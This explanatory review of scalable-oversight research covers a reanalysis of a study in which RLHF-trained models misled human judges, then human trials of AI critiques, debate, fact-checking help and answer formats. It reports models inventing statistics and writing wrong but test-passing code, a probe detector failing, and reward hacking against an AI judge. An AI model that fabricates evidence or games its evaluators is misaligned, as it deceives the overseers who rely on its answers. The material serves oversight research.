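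As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on ground truth instead. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the smaller rise was partly because this training did not improve the explanations. They often left people unsure, and the researchers counted unsure verdicts as rejections.

Judges in the reading trial had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Even before reinforcement learning, they were wrong on more than 40% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so the trial is better evidence about hurried judges than careful ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the judges' ability or collect feedback more detailed than whether an answer was right.

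### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before and more plausible afterwards. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics on the economic benefits, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model was also less likely to begin by defending one option and end by defending the other.

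Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while those from the earlier version typically failed the first. In one case, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The earlier version's program was split into clearly named parts, so the judge could find the mistake by reading the code. The trained model's program used nested loops with no separate functions, so the judge resorted to writing tests, all of which the program passed.

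Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal state, much as SOLiD's lie detector does. Their detector separated good and bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing, possibly because that model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

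### Missing information in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on this work using feedback from AI instead of people. They reproduced the original training result on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward: the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

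They then searched the code and found two problems with the reading task. The first was that the model received only the beginning of each story during training. The limit was 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model mostly had to guess and then defend its guess.

The second problem was that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but not the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The reward model based on QuALITY verdicts had also been trained without the stories.

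For programming, the code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened about a third of them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, and a program that is cut off partway usually fails its tests. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have taught the model to write dense code, which people find harder to check.

Chandna and colleagues consider both reading problems major bugs by the standards of commercial training. The bugs matter because Wen and colleagues presented their study as one of "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast to earlier work that deliberately induced deception. Chandna and colleagues also object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or explain why it would be realistic.

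### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, reading with the Chatbot Arena reward. They made three changes:

1. They gave the full story to both the model in training and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle much longer texts.
3. They had the model reason before answering, and gave the reward model new instructions, which included distrusting any quotation that didn't match the story.

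Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

To separate the effects, they ran the new model and instructions with the original restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original experiment, which undermines their claim that the two information problems fully explain why reward originally rose while accuracy fell. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and they didn't test which. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

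Their measure is also narrower than the one in the human trial. They counted a run as exploiting the reward only if reward rose and accuracy fell. A run in which accuracy stayed flat while the model's arguments became more persuasive wouldn't count, even though the model would mislead people more often.

The paper doesn't specify whether the control run on ground truth used the same shortened stories. If it did, the model could improve at reading despite them, perhaps by learning from the few questions it could answer or from clues in the options. The reward model's lack of a story would then have mattered more than the model's own.

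Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human trial, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. If the false-positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as in the original trial, people would have accepted about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers after training, down from about 24 before. They would have been misled less often overall because the model made fewer mistakes, even though each mistake was harder to reject.

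### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues first published their findings on LessWrong, an online forum, on 1 December 2025, with a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their original claim. Wen's team say that flaws in the reward were part of the design, but that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, and that whether behaviour counts as intended is a matter of degree.

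They also defend the setup as realistic. They say popular training software often shortens texts, and leading laboratories can afford to train on long ones but many other companies may not be able to. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They also cite earlier studies whose judges couldn't see the full text.

This last comparison is imperfect. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in one of those studies had a tool that verified quotations, and some heard a debate between two sides. The reward model had neither, and it also had less information than the judges in Wen and colleagues' own trial, who could search the passage for a suspicious quotation even if they couldn't read all of it.

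The reply is more convincing about the team's intentions than about how typical the training was. The team could have produced misleading answers unintentionally and still have used a setup that few developers would choose. Wen's team now describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model built to study a problem under controlled conditions. This is a more modest claim than the paper's claim that the behaviour emerges from standard practice.

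### What the objections affect

| Original finding | Effect of the re-examination | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy didn't improve with the Chatbot Arena reward | Reversed in the corrected run | Which changes, apart from the full story, were needed |
| People accepted more wrong answers with that reward | Less likely to apply to ordinary training | People's verdicts on the corrected model |
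| The same pattern with the QuALITY reward | Open to the same objections | A corrected run of any kind |
| Wrong programs became harder to spot | Length limits may explain some of it | Training with longer limits |
| The detector failed on the model trained with RLHF | Not directly addressed | A detector on a model trained without the length limits |

None of the objections affects the human verdicts themselves. People accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, even on the reading task, where they had access to the story and the reward model didn't. So what the models learned from a reward that couldn't check facts carried over to people who could check at least some of them.

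The programming result has held up best so far, mostly because nobody has rerun the experiment. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits accounted for most of the result. However, it rests on only ten judges, and the reward was a hand-written rule, not a model trained on people's approval, so the setup is closer to RLVR with too few tests. Zhang's experiment with incomplete tests found almost no loss of accuracy, but it had no human judges, so it couldn't show whether the wrong programs had become harder to recognise.

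### Related studies since 2025

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading somebody with literally true statements). This is evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show how many people came to believe something false.

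*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) does measure how well models persuade people. The researchers trained models on conversations that had changed people's minds, and also used a reward model for persuasiveness. This training could make the models substantially more persuasive. But persuasion was the goal, so the study shows that developers can train for it, not that it appears as a side effect of training on approval. Nor does being more persuasive by itself make a model misleading, since a persuasive argument may be correct.

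Wen and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers before and after models were trained on a substitute for those people's approval. Neither of the other two studies did this, so the trial by Wen and colleagues remains the most direct evidence, despite the problems with how they trained the models.

### From an incentive to an effect

Chandna and colleagues think it is clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in deployed products whose developers trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that the original trial shows how much misleading behaviour this incentive produces when hired labellers give the feedback, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

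Training on approval creates an incentive to mislead whenever some wrong answers earn more approval than correct ones, as in the earlier calculation with persuasive answers. Whether a model acts on that incentive depends partly on what else would earn approval. In the corrected run, the model could find the answer in the story and the reward model could check it, so training made the model more accurate. In the original run, the model usually didn't have the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so making a better argument was one of the few ways to raise the reward.

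Neither team tested a model that could read the full story while its reward model could not. That setup would be closer to the case developers worry about, in which a labeller judges a system that knows more than she does, and to what Wen's team say they meant to imitate by withholding the story. The model could answer correctly, but its reward would depend only on how correct the answer looked. Having people judge its answers under a time limit, before and after training, would show whether a model learns to mislead them even when it has the information to answer correctly.

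## Human trials of AI help for labellers

In Wen and colleagues' trial, people had three minutes to judge reading answers based on a long passage, with no assistant to help them. A developer could give such judges an AI system that lists possible flaws, collects evidence or argues for the opposite verdict. But the assistant will sometimes be wrong, and labellers who rely on it too much can then be less accurate than they would have been alone.

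To show that AI help is worth having, a trial has to compare helped labellers with the AI alone as well as with unhelped labellers. If the AI is more accurate than a labeller, she can improve just by copying it, and the developer could use the AI without her. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They typically fell short when the AI was more accurate than the person.

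### Showing the labeller a critique

In an early trial of critiques at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries and showed its critiques to labellers who were looking for flaws themselves. Labellers with this help found more flaws than labellers without it, in about the same time per answer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The labellers edited only 15% of the model's points that they used.

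They also gave the answers lower ratings, but lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because a long list of complaints can make a good answer look bad. To test accuracy, researchers need answers whose flaws they already know.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from such answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a model in the GPT-4 family to review Python programs written by ChatGPT:

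1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if she had caught it in a code review.
2. She runs an existing AI critic on the program three times, and it should miss the bug at least once.
3. She compares three AI critiques with her own description. She rates whether each one catches the bug, whether it invents problems or dwells on trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall.
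4. The developers use her overall ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

Since the contractor knows where the bug is, she can tell a critique that finds it from one that only sounds expert. Critics trained only on comparisons from programs without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique of those programs was better.

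Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search. The critic has to quote a passage from the program and comment on it, then move on to another passage. At each stage the search tries several continuations and keeps the best two. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages quoted}$$

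Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes three passages, and another scores 1.2 and quotes six. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the first critique ranks higher, with a total of 2.3 against 1.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the second ranks higher, with 3.6 against 3.2. The developer can therefore get more thorough or more cautious critiques by changing $\lambda$, without retraining the critic. Nobody knows which setting produces the best labels, because testing each one would take a separate round of RLHF.

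### CriticGPT compared with people

The human reviewers were contractors who label data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each program. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

These contractors preferred the AI critique to the human one 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, and more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been inserted. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The 63% figure better reflects everyday mistakes, but a labeller had already caught every one of those bugs, so they were easier for people to find.

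McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which the contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. Teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. Teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone but made fewer false claims, though people working alone made the fewest. People therefore contributed to the teams mostly by filtering out the AI's mistakes.

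In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers from real training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

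These percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a flaw, so part of the difference may come from selecting suspicious answers rather than helping people judge them. There was also no ground truth, and some reviewers may have believed flaws that the critic invented. The result is stronger evidence for using a critic to choose which labels to recheck than for how much a critique improves a person's judgement of a given answer.

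### When a critique helps the judge

More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when critiques improve verdicts. The judges were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. A proposer model answered programming and logic problems, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. In some runs the judge was also given a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer.

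The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where it cut false positives by 7 to 10 points compared with giving the judge only the proposer's defence. False negatives barely changed. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to summarise. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further replies between the two sides added no measurable improvement.

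People don't always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of judgements where the AI was wrong, not much more than the 17% where it was right. A labelling tool that records only the final rating would lose some of what the experts noticed.

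AI critiques can be hard to judge, so a developer might have people judge critiques of the critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a small test of this on exam questions. On one set of maths questions, the AI's answers were right 46% of the time. People who critiqued those answers reached the right result 53% of the time, and people who went on to critique AI critiques did so 56% of the time. The extra level added only 3 points, and people at that level had more material to work from. On an English test with a larger model, people took 22 minutes per question when answering it themselves and 15 minutes at the last stage of critique.

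### When copying the AI would have been better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a chatbot beat both the chatbot alone and people alone on difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

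For their own trial, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people on Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, before and after questioning GPT-3.5, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Participants knew that the chatbot was right most of the time, and its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

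People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot every time. People ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways.

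Half of the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement wasn't statistically reliable. They did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Seeing both sides made people less willing to adopt the chatbot's answer, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

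In a second trial, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web. Searching made them more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Some participants also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI system that is more accurate than people overall may still be less accurate than them on some recognisable group of cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, applied this idea to fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini, with careful human labels as ground truth. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It repeats this process 50 times, takes the most common verdict as final, and uses the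 share of attempts that agree with it as the confidence score.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited on Prolific, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority vote on each sentence. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%.

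Jain and colleagues therefore sent those 280 sentences to people and left the other 1,638 to the AI, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. SOLiD similarly uses a lie detector to select which answers the experts see. The method works only if the confidence score is lower when the AI is likely to be wrong, and if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on those cases. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set. A range of other cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

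### Which parts of a fact-check to show

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people more accurate on the sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence. They tested nine ways of showing raters the fact-checker's work, and a tenth group got no help. Each group had about 72 people, who averaged roughly four minutes per sentence. The table shows results for some of the groups on these 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right, though not every group saw that verdict.

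| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
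| Two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The exact gain is uncertain because the two figures in the first row imply a baseline closer to 67%. Fuller displays helped more when the AI was right, but raters over-relied on the AI, which cancelled the benefit. They also over-relied on it when they saw only its verdict and confidence. Unlike a verdict, which mainly gives raters an answer to copy, a quotation can help them even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

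Over-reliance could harm training more than one would expect from a small fall in average accuracy. If labellers all copy the AI's wrong verdict, their errors become systematic and a majority vote can't correct them.

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quoted evidence, so that they could take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The system with unaided people had scored 89.3%, but the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and many people in the pool had gained practice since then.

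In a later round, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%, which suggests that they had improved with practice. The combined system scored 90.3% without giving people any AI help, so some of the earlier rise to 91.3% may also have come from practice. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display made it significantly worse. Developers who give labellers an assistant need to test it again as the labellers gain experience, since help that benefits beginners can make experienced ones less accurate.

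### Debate and the hidden passage

In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and the labeller picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the method for AI oversight in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The usual control is consultancy, where one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which in most trials is wrong half the time.

The first human trials used QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022),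 by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy was again about the same with and without the debate.

Longer debates gave better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates between people about passages that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single consultant. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When AI models took the place of the human advisers, debate had no advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from a single consultant. This was partly because the AI models of the time argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could easily tell when a single AI consultant was wrong.

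Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used more persuasive AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates and 60% of the time without them. More capable debaters made judges more accurate, but more capable consultants caused judges to make more errors when they argued for a false answer.

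These gains are hard to interpret because the judges couldn't read the passage. Suppose the question is why a captain lied about his cargo, and only the debaters have the story. The debater with the correct answer can quote the sentence that gives the reason. That evidence makes the judge more accurate, whether or not the debate made her better at weighing arguments. She could have found the same sentence by reading the story.

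Labellers can often see the whole answer but lack the expertise to judge it. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. Trials that hide the text from the judge are more relevant when a labeller can't read all the material, such as a long contract or a large program, and needs somebody to find the important part.

### Debates on claims that people already have opinions about

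Two newer trials tested debate on factual claims instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges, all recruited on Prolific, held mainstream views about the disease, and half held sceptical ones. Each judge gave a verdict before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. A session took about 11 minutes.

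In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. They recruited 507 people on Prolific across five conditions, and each person judged only one case. Debates were at most 600 words long. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

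The table sets these trials beside the earlier ones. The accuracy figures are for judgements made after the debate or the control.

| Trial | What the advisers had that judges lacked | Control | Accuracy: debate vs control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both trials | The full passage | No arguments | About equal |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The passage | Consultancy | 84% vs 74% |
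| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The passage | Consultancy | 78% vs 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | The passage | No debate | 88% vs 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources to cite | Consultancy | 70.1% vs 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | No special access, only greater knowledge | Consultancy | 57.6% vs 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference between the two methods. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The debaters had sources to cite, so some of the benefit may again have come from the evidence they passed on.

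Carro and colleagues removed that advantage, and judges' accuracy still rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among judges with a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its rise may have been a return towards the average. With about a hundred people per condition, chance could also explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

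Combining verdicts helped more than discussing them. With a majority vote of several judges, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. Some groups also discussed the case after reading the debate, which left their accuracy unchanged at about 62%. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A developer could keep these confident judges' labels and send the remaining cases to somebody else, much as Jain and colleagues did using the AI's confidence.

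### Is consultancy a fair control?

Debate looks good compared with consultancy partly because the consultant argues for a wrong answer in half of the sessions. A real assistant would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right, so Elasky and colleagues let their proposer defend its own answer.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges gave the correct verdict in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would be correct in about 75% of sessions, compared with 70% after a debate. Someone who only wants an answer could therefore do better with a single good consultant than with a debate.

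By contrast, a developer who uses the verdicts to train the adviser needs judges to approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, and $J$ measures that difference. Judges accepted a consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was correct and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so $J$ was 0.21. In the debates, the correct side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, so $J$ was 0.40. On these figures, debate would give a training signal almost twice as strong, however often the adviser is right. This assumes that judges' reactions stay the same as training makes the advisers more persuasive.

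Other evidence suggests that a single adviser gives a weak signal on difficult questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed a question with a language model that argued for either a true or a false answer. The model was equally persuasive either way when people had little confidence in their own view, but its arguments for a falsehood were less successful when they were already confident of the truth. Labellers are least confident on the hardest questions, where the developer most needs their approval to depend on the truth.

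### From better labels to a better model

All of these trials measured people's verdicts or critiques, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on labels that people had produced with different amounts of help. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added preference pairs that the same people had labelled in three ways.

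| What labellers had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Notes and a strict checking procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs. In a check beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the sets may explain the gain of 0.4 in the first row. The gain of 3.2 in the last row is too large to explain this way. But it can't be attributed to AI help alone, because the procedure also required labellers to search the web when checking facts and to have an AI model run any code. Labellers could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves.

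These scores don't show whether a language model trained against the reward model would write better answers. There is some evidence on this question for debate, but it comes from training with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge heard only from the answer's author, the trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic arguing against the author, the judge stayed accurate and the trained model solved more problems, with a PGR of 45%. The researchers warn that the critic can also learn to exploit the judge if nothing constrains it.

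Recchia and colleagues tried a simple way to pass people's skill on to a model. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each of their 192 participants and told it to question itself in the same style when answering 72 new questions. They aimed to raise its accuracy from 75% to 85%. No participant's conversations achieved this, but the best reached 84.9%.

To settle whether AI critiques for labellers lead to a better model, McAleese and colleagues suggest running RLHF once with labels from people who have a critic and once with labels from people who don't, then comparing the programs that the two models write. They considered this experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also say it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

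## Human trials of answers made easier to check

Critiques and debates supplement an answer that a model has already written. Developers can also make the answer itself easier for labellers to check. For example, the model can quote its evidence, mark the facts it used, or set out its reasoning so that mistakes are easier to see.

### Answers that carry their evidence

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that searches the web and gives references for what it writes. Labellers then only have to judge whether the sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. The developers argue that judging support is much easier, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague. They could also give labellers a clearer procedure, which improves agreement. A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite,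 a DeepMind model that backs its answers with quotations. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, GopherCite's developers used human preferences to train it to give answers that were both plausible and supported.

A supported answer can still be false. In the leap-year example, a model could quote a website that gives only the four-year rule. The quotation would be genuine and would support the answer "29 days", so a labeller who judged only the support would approve it. WebGPT's developers acknowledge that their procedure gave the model an incentive to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence.

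### Sources, explanations and accuracy

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how sources and explanations affect people's judgement. They asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers and showed them answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column gives $J$, the first figure minus the second.

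| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Without sources, $J$ was negative, so a model trained on these verdicts would tend to get worse. With sources, $J$ was slightly positive. The values were low partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often more plausible.

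The sources were real and mostly accurate, even when the answer above them was wrong. People could therefore often have discovered the mistake by opening the sources, but they clicked on one in only 22–28% of cases. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking trial avoided this problem by showing the quoted evidence on the screen, which may be one reason it helped raters at first.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with consistent ones, so an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if it makes the mistake visible.

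### Citations that raise trust whether or not they are valid

Several studies have measured how much people trust answers with citations, but not whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the largest, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 people representative of US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable and complete the answers seemed. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

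*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a similar result from a website where people asked their own questions. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some were random citations taken from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people with doubts may have been more likely to check.

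This habit also affects the labels that developers train on. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two answers people preferred when both came from models that search the web. Supporting citations and irrelevant citations predicted preference almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A model trained on such preferences could increase its reward by adding irrelevant citations.

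More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for answering questions about research papers that matches each claim in an answer with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with a standard one, but they relied on its answers about as much and were equally confident. A study of this size could have missed a modest change in reliance.

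*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of recent models that search the web, suggests that checking citations would be worth the effort. Some models often answered from search result previews without opening a page. On one set of questions, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers were unfaithful to their source, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. A labeller who opened a source and found that it didn't support the claim would therefore have a strong reason to reject the answer.

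### Highlights and diagrams

The layout of an answer can also change how well people judge it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. Readers saw each fact in the same colour in the question and the answer. The format did not reduce the models' accuracy, and on average they did slightly better with it on most kinds of task.

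To test the highlights on people, the researchers took 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without highlights. They showed 63 students ten answers each, either all highlighted or all plain, and gave them two minutes per answer.

The highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Accuracy on correct answers rose from 79% to 84%, but with about 30 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy on wrong answers fell from 72% to 55%. A highlight shows that the answer used a fact from the question, but not that it used the fact correctly.

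Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still make people more accurate overall, because models are right most of the time. Based on the trial's figures, this holds if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. A user might accept that trade to save time, but it is bad for a developer who trains on the verdicts, because the highlights lowered $J$ from 0.51 to 0.39.

Other formats gave better results in a trial reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Each of 125 people reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. They had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the step with the mistake.

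| Format | Accuracy | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured numbers | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking each value to the values it came from | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

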